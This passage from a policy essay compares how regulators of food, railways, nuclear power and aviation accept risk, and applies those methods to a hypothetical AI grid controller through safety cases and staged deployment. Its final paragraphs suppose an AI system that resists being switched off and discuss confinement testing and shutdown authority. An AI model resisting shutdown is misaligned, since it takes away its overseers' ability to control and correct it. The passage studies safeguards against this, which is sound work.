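European regulators also have little practice with it for crops. *Complexity Meets Risk* (2025) reports that every GM crop notified for import into the EU as food or feed had gone through a comparative assessment. Whenever a crop differed from its comparator, EFSA had accepted the company's argument that the difference was within natural variation and didn't affect safety. Perhaps all these crops were as safe as conventional ones, but the record would look the same if the range of natural variation were too wide to reveal a problem.

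*New developments in biotechnology applied to microorganisms* (2024) found that comparison worked under existing guidance in nine of twelve case studies of microorganisms. One of the exceptions was a microalga whose parent strain had never been in the food chain. Assessors could compare the microalga with its parent to see what the modification had done, but they didn't know enough about the parent to treat it as safe. For a strain of *E. coli* with no history in food, the review suggests using general knowledge about that group of bacteria instead. This approach makes sense when close relatives behave alike, but it provides weaker evidence than a record of people eating the strain itself.

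The EU has recently given equivalence a larger role in regulating some edited plants. Parliament adopted new rules for them on 17 June 2026 (European Parliament, *New genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation in sustainable agriculture*, 2026). Plants in the first category, which meet criteria of equivalence to conventional plants, follow a simplified pathway, while the rest stay under an adapted version of the GM rules (Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti, *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU*). As with medical devices, equivalence determines how much scrutiny a first-category product gets, so protection depends heavily on whether the criteria capture the changes that affect safety.

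### Using the food rules for other new functions

Regulators of other technologies could also set an explicit rule for when to stop comparing a new product with an existing one. For the AI system that re-switches a national grid every second, they could decide in advance that the human operators' safety record stops being the baseline once a controller acts before the effects of its earlier actions have settled. The developer would then have to provide a full assessment. This would give a new product its own regulatory route, as De Novo classification does for medical devices. The Codex footnote adds a useful restriction, under which the first such controller would not automatically become the baseline for the second.

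Separate comparators could also help in assessing AI. Engineers could simulate the same grid with and without the AI to see what its actions change. They could then check records of slower switching by human operators to judge which of those changes have caused trouble before. Together, the comparisons would show which changes to investigate, though neither would establish that the AI is safe.

The vitamin maize example is harder to apply to rapid switching. Assessors could treat the vitamin and its enzymes as additions to a plant that otherwise stayed much the same, and could check whether the rest of the plant had changed. Rapid switching changes how power flows through the whole network, so engineers can't assess it separately and assume that the rest of the grid behaves as before.

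Food assessors also start with more knowledge than regulators of most new technologies. People have eaten maize and wheat for thousands of years, and they commonly eat relatives of even the wild tomato. From this experience they have learned which plants are poisonous and which need cooking, though it can't rule out every slow or rare harm. People have no comparable experience with a task that nobody has performed.

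Food also has a measurable composition. International guidelines list the nutrients, toxicants and allergens to check in each major crop, and samples from several fields represent the whole harvest reasonably well. Even then, assessors must know what to look for. Wheat with less of one gluten protein may make more of another, so a test that measured only the first would miss the increase. Engineers have no such agreed list for a grid controller, and its behaviour depends on the state of the network, which has far too many possible states to sample in the same way.

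## Risk limits without a comparator

When European food assessors have no suitable comparator, they examine the new food on its own and judge whether it is safe enough. Railway and nuclear regulators have faced the same problem with new machines, and some have defined "safe enough" as a numerical limit. They can apply this limit to a machine with no predecessor, but somebody still has to show that the machine meets it.

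### Three grounds for accepting a railway hazard

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013* (2013) requires a company planning a significant change to a railway to identify every reasonably foreseeable hazard and show that the risk is acceptable. The company can choose among three grounds for accepting a risk and may use different ones for different hazards. An independent body checks the work but may not dictate the choice.

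The simplest ground for accepting a risk is a code of practice, meaning written rules that are relevant to the hazard and widely recognised in the industry. If the company follows the code, the risk counts as acceptable without further analysis. As van Veen explains in *Is it safe enough?* (2014), if a new train can brake as hard as the law requires, its braking is acceptable, and nobody has to discuss whether the requirement is strict enough.

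The company can instead compare its system with a reference system that has proved acceptably safe in use and would still qualify for approval today. The reference system must have similar functions and interfaces, and work under similar operating and environmental conditions. If the new system differs from it, the company must show that the new one is at least as safe. These conditions are stricter than the FDA's rules for predicates. Similar conditions would probably have excluded the three oldest ancestors of the ASR hip, because surgeons had abandoned them long before 2008.

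If neither ground covers a hazard, the company must explicitly estimate how often it would cause an accident and how bad the accident would be. Two numerical targets apply to failures of electronic systems.

| Most credible result of the failure | Highest acceptable failure rate | Equivalent for one system running continuously |
|---|---|---|
| An accident that typically affects many people and kills several | 1 in a billion per operating hour | Once in about 114,000 years |
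| An accident that typically affects very few people and kills at least one | 1 in 10 million per operating hour | Once in about 1,140 years |

The targets cover only failures that can cause the accident without anything else going wrong, and they don't apply to purely mechanical parts or to a country's railway as a whole. Companies must also control systematic faults, such as design mistakes, through quality processes suited to the target. Many of an AI model's errors are systematic too. If the hypothetical grid-switching AI chooses a dangerous pattern for a certain state of the network, it may do so every time that state occurs, so its hourly failure rate depends on how often the state occurs.

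Developers of driverless trains have already had to work without an applicable code of practice. *Mainline Automatic Train Horn and Brake Performance Metric* (2023) explains that no standards exist for a system that monitors the track and sounds the horn or brakes. Its developers must compare it with human drivers or estimate the risk explicitly, which requires data on braking, the route, likely obstacles and passengers. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System for GoA 4 Freight Trains* (2023) estimates the risk explicitly by combining statistical tests with a probabilistic model. It covers only speeds up to 120 km/h because nobody had published reliable failure probabilities for camera-based detection on faster trains.

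The regulation also offers some protection against baseline drift. When a company decides whether a change is significant, it must take into account all recent changes to the same system that it judged insignificant. It must also consider how novel the change is and whether the company could monitor and reverse it.

### The French and German rules

France uses a principle called GAMAB. Haugen and Rausand's *Risk acceptance criteria* describes it as requiring a new guided transport system to be at least as good overall as any equivalent existing one. "Overall" means a weakness in one place can be offset by a strength in another. French law now words the principle as "at least equivalent overall" and applies it to automated road vehicles too.

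STRMTG's *Guide d'application relatif au principe GAME pour les STRA* (2025), from the French state's technical service for guided transport, explains how developers of automated road transport systems should apply the GAME principle. The reference system must have run for at least two years with a good record. Developers must also consider how good practice has advanced since it was designed, so the baseline can rise. They may not count the lives saved when passengers switch from ordinary cars, so they cannot use that benefit to excuse a less safe vehicle.

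If no comparable system exists, French law allows a separate safety study. The developer sets a target from the accident records of other kinds of transport, then adds a safety margin because the vehicle is new and the public is sensitive to accidents involving automation.

The German rule, minimum endogenous mortality (MEM), starts from the risk of death in daily life. Haugen and Rausand explain that it counts deaths from "technological facts", which include work, machines, transport and sport. It doesn't count natural deaths, despite its name. In developed countries this risk is lowest between the ages of 5 and 15, at about 2 in 10,000 per person per year. A new transport system may add at most 1 in 100,000, which is 5% of that minimum. Twenty systems that each added the maximum would double the risk for anyone exposed to all of them.

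A limit on each person's average risk also does little to rule out disasters. In a country of 60 million people, a system that exposes everyone to the maximum risk under the MEM limit would kill an average of 600 people a year. A system with a 1% yearly chance of killing 60,000 people at once has the same average. To address this, Britain's safety regulator treats an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if it is expected to happen more often than once in 5,000 years.

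### Absolute limits that began as comparisons

The best-known number in nuclear safety is a core-damage frequency below 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year. *Nuclear Reactor Risk Assessment* (What is Nuclear) calls it a subsidiary goal, which designers use to show approximate compliance with broader public health goals. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1986 policy set no numerical goal for core damage (NRC, 1997). It did set a goal that a plant should add no more than 0.1% to nearby residents' risk of fatal cancer. At the rate What is Nuclear lists, 200 cancer deaths per 100,000 people a year, this allows about two more deaths a year per million people.

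The goal for cancer is therefore based on a comparison with other causes of death. The NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* describes an earlier proposal, made by the NRC's advisory committee in 1980, that compared nuclear power with coal. The committee cited estimates that pollution from a coal plant would kill 10 to 200 people for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours, a little more than a year's output from a large plant. It proposed that nuclear power cause no more than 10 delayed cancer deaths for the same amount of electricity, and ideally fewer than two.

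The committee also proposed a goal of 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year for large-scale melting of the fuel. Given the possibility of earthquakes and sabotage, it doubted that anyone could show with great confidence that melting was much rarer than that. This doubt influenced the goal and led the committee to add a separate limit on how often a melt could lead to a large release of radiation.

Aviation's limit of one in a billion per flight-hour has a similar history. *Regulatory Article 1230*, a British military aviation rule, traces accepted practice to past accidents, in which technical faults caused about one crash per 10 million flying hours. A large airliner was assumed to have about 100 possible failures that could each cause a crash, and dividing the crash rate equally among them gives a limit of one in a billion per flight-hour for each.

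Regulators who adopt such a limit also accept its assumptions. An AI system with 10,000 separate ways to cause a crash could meet the aviation limit for each one and still crash every 100,000 hours on average. Limits for a single unit also don't account for how many units are operating. If 400 reactors each had a core-damage frequency of exactly 1 in 10,000 a year, one of them would suffer core damage every 25 years on average.

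These limits are still useful for unprecedented tasks because regulators derived them by comparing harms, not tasks. Nobody has reconfigured a national grid every second, but people have lived through blackouts and can decide how many they will tolerate in return for the benefits. Estimating how many blackouts the new system will cause is harder.

### The grid controller under the railway rule

Suppose a regulator applied the three railway grounds to the grid-switching AI, one hazard at a time. All the numbers here are invented.

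| Hazard | Ground | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A worn circuit breaker fails to open | Code of practice | Acceptable if the AI keeps each breaker within its rated number of operations |
| The AI chooses a pattern that overloads a line once the network has settled | Reference system | Possibly acceptable, if the AI uses the same checks as today's operators and performs as well |
| The AI reacts to disturbances from its own earlier switching and causes a national collapse | Explicit estimation | No code exists, and the operators worked under different conditions because they waited between actions |

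The first two hazards show that an unprecedented system can contain familiar parts, which don't need a new kind of assessment. For the third, the regulator has to set a limit. The regulator could allow one collapse in 1,000 years, the rate assumed for today's operators, or choose a stricter limit because a collapse would kill people.

### The rule of three

The most direct evidence would be a long trial without a failure. If failures happen at random at an average rate of r per hour, the probability of none in n hours is e^(−rn). We can rule out a rate with 95% confidence if this probability is at most 5%, which means rn is at least about 3. So after n hours without a failure, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/n per hour, a result known as the rule of three.

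| Limit on collapses | Hours without a collapse | Years on one grid |
|---|---|---|
| Once in 100 years | 2.6 million | 300 |
| Once in 1,000 years | 26 million | 3,000 |
| Once in 5,000 years | 131 million | 15,000 |
| 1 in a billion per hour | 3 billion | 342,000 |

A single collapse during the trial would raise the requirement by more than half, because the 3.0 in the calculation would become 4.7. Van Veen doubts that testing can reveal failure rates of even one in a million or one in 10 million, and the table supports that doubt for any system with only one copy. Under the same rule, a short record proves little about a small fleet. If 20 automated shuttles each ran 4,000 hours a year, they would log 160,000 hours in the two years that France requires of a reference system. If no fatal accident occurred in that time, the fatal accident rate would probably be below one per 53,000 hours,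 a limit almost 190 times the railway target for accidents that kill one person.

Engineers could collect 3,000 years of experience in less than four months by running 10,000 simulated grids at normal speed, but those years count only if the simulator includes whatever would cause a real collapse. Suppose experts see a 10% chance that it omits a mechanism that would cause a collapse once in 100 years. That possibility alone adds 10% × 1% = 0.1% to the annual risk, which equals the entire 1-in-1,000 limit, and running the simulator longer cannot reduce it.

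The 10% figure is a judgement. An estimate of 5% would leave half the limit for other causes, and an estimate of 20% would put the risk at twice the limit. The EU regulation requires explicit estimates to be robust, so that minor changes in assumptions don't significantly change the requirements. An estimate that depends this much on one expert's doubt would have trouble meeting that standard.

Adding a barrier can make the evidence easier to collect. The railway rule allows a function a less demanding target if something outside the system provides the same level of safety. Engineers could install a separate device that stops all switching when the network starts to swing dangerously. If the AI caused such a swing at most once a year and the device failed at most once in 1,000 attempts, collapses from this cause would stay within the limit. By the rule of three, showing that both rates hold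 would take three years without a dangerous swing and 3,000 tests of the device without a failure.

This calculation works only if the two failures are independent. If the device relies on the same measurements as the AI, one corrupted signal could cause both to fail. Engineers would need to give the device its own sensors and test it before letting the AI switch anything.

### Estimates based on expert judgement

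The main objection to absolute limits is that nobody can reliably estimate the risk of a system with no track record. Van Veen, writing about railways, says that when a system is totally new, most of the data are educated guesses and people can identify only the risks they can imagine. He still thinks the analysis is worth doing because it helps engineers make the design as safe as they reasonably can.

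Comparing a new system with a reference system also requires expert judgement. Somebody has to decide whether the reference system's record still applies, and with the ASR hip and vaginal mesh, that judgement was wrong. With an explicit estimate, other people can at least see which guesses they need to challenge.

A risk estimate involves less guesswork when it can start from the risk without AI, as in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. Suppose 50 groups a year attempt a serious cyberattack and 1% succeed, which gives 0.5 successful attacks a year. If a new model raised the success rate to 1.2%, it would add 0.1 attacks a year. Past records can support the number of groups and the original success rate, so experts have to judge only the increase. Loss-of-control scenarios have no such baseline, so experts have to judge nearly everything.

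Disagreement among experts doesn't always matter. Suppose some of them think the model would raise the success rate to 1.1% and others think 2%. The model would then add between 0.05 and 0.5 attacks a year. If the limit were one additional attack a year, the model would meet it by every expert's estimate. If the limit were 0.1, the estimates wouldn't show whether the model met it, and the developer would need better evidence or stronger safeguards.

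Koessler and colleagues accept that risk estimates for AI are still highly unreliable. They recommend that companies use a risk limit to help decide which capabilities would be too dangerous without further safeguards, and then rely mainly on tests of those capabilities. In the cyberattack example, a limit of 0.1 additional attacks allows a success rate of up to 1.2%. Experts would estimate which test score corresponds to that rate, and a model that reached the score would trigger stronger safeguards. The experts still have to guess, but they do so before a particular release depends on the answer, which leaves less room for wishful thinking.

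The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) similarly uses numerical safety goals to help determine which safety measures are adequate. In 1979 its advisory committee acknowledged that engineering judgement would often be the only or main basis for a decision, but thought numerical goals would provide "yardsticks" for that judgement. The NRC later stated that its safety goals are "goals" and not limits. This flexibility makes sense when estimates are poor, but it also makes it easier for a company to explain away a bad result. Koessler and colleagues warn that a risk limit may encourage companies to produce artificially low estimates, and they consider regulators the most legitimate bodies to set one.

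### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Its author starts with a main claim, such as "this controller will cause a national collapse less than once in 1,000 years", and divides it into smaller claims that evidence can support. For the grid controller, the smaller claims might be that the protective device can override every command, that it has its own sensors, and that no other route to a collapse is likely. Lee, Zhu and colleagues propose a structured way to build such cases for AI.

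A safety case can combine all three railway grounds, but evidence about the parts isn't enough. STRMTG requires developers to justify the safety of the whole system as well as each safety measure, because parts that are safe separately may not work safely together.

The argument relies on expert judgement mainly for the claim that no other route to a collapse is likely. A long argument can also look stronger than it is. If an argument depends on ten independent claims, each with a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all ten are true is about 60%.

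A safety case lets critics see which claims are weak, so its author can redesign the system to depend on them less. For example, to support a claim that the AI will never choose a dangerous sequence of actions, experts must predict its behaviour in more situations than anyone can test. It is easier to support a claim that the protective device will interrupt any dangerous sequence, because engineers can create such sequences in a laboratory. Relying on the device therefore requires less expert judgement, but reviewers still have to ask whether it can recognise every kind of danger.

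### Staged deployment

Developers can also collect evidence through staged deployment, in which they start with a limited use and expand it only if results meet conditions set beforehand. A stopping rule specifies which results will make them pause or return to an earlier stage.

The grid controller could first recommend actions without carrying them out, then carry them out only in a region with 1% of the country's customers. A regional collapse would cause about 9 million customer-hours of outage, compared with 900 million for a national one. The AI could also start slowly and speed up in stages. Most of the stages should fall between one action a minute and one a second, where the effects of successive actions start to overlap. Stages at one action an hour or one every five minutes would reveal little about the main hazard, because the network would settle between actions.

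Waiting for a collapse would be a poor stopping rule. By the rule of three, three months without one shows only that the rate is probably below 12 a year. Developers need warning signs that occur more often, such as swings in the network that die away by themselves. Suppose engineers expect one such swing a month if the system is working properly and four if it is becoming dangerous. They decide to stop the system after three swings in a month. If swings occur independently, this rule would stop a safe system in about 8% of months. It would have a 76% chance of stopping a dangerous one in the first month and a 94% chance within two.

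Experts still choose the warning signs and the limit, but staged deployment tests their judgement against what happens. If they predicted one swing a month and observed four, they would know their model was wrong before the AI controlled the whole country. Staged deployment therefore answers the objection about guesswork more directly than any other approach in this section. The test is still incomplete, because swings that pass between regions may appear only when the AI controls several of them, and some failures may give no warning.

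The rule must also bind the people who would prefer to continue. A developer can rewrite its own commitments, as Anthropic did in February 2026 when it replaced its promise to pause. For the grid, the network operator or the regulator should have the power to switch the AI off without the developer's consent.

Staged deployment is least suitable when the first serious failure can't be undone. The grid operator can return to slow switching after a bad week if it keeps enough trained staff. A developer that publishes a model's parameters can't take back downloaded copies, so it has to complete its stages before publication. If an AI system could resist being switched off, the developer would need evidence from tests in confinement before the first real stage, and would have to judge whether the system would behave the same way outside.
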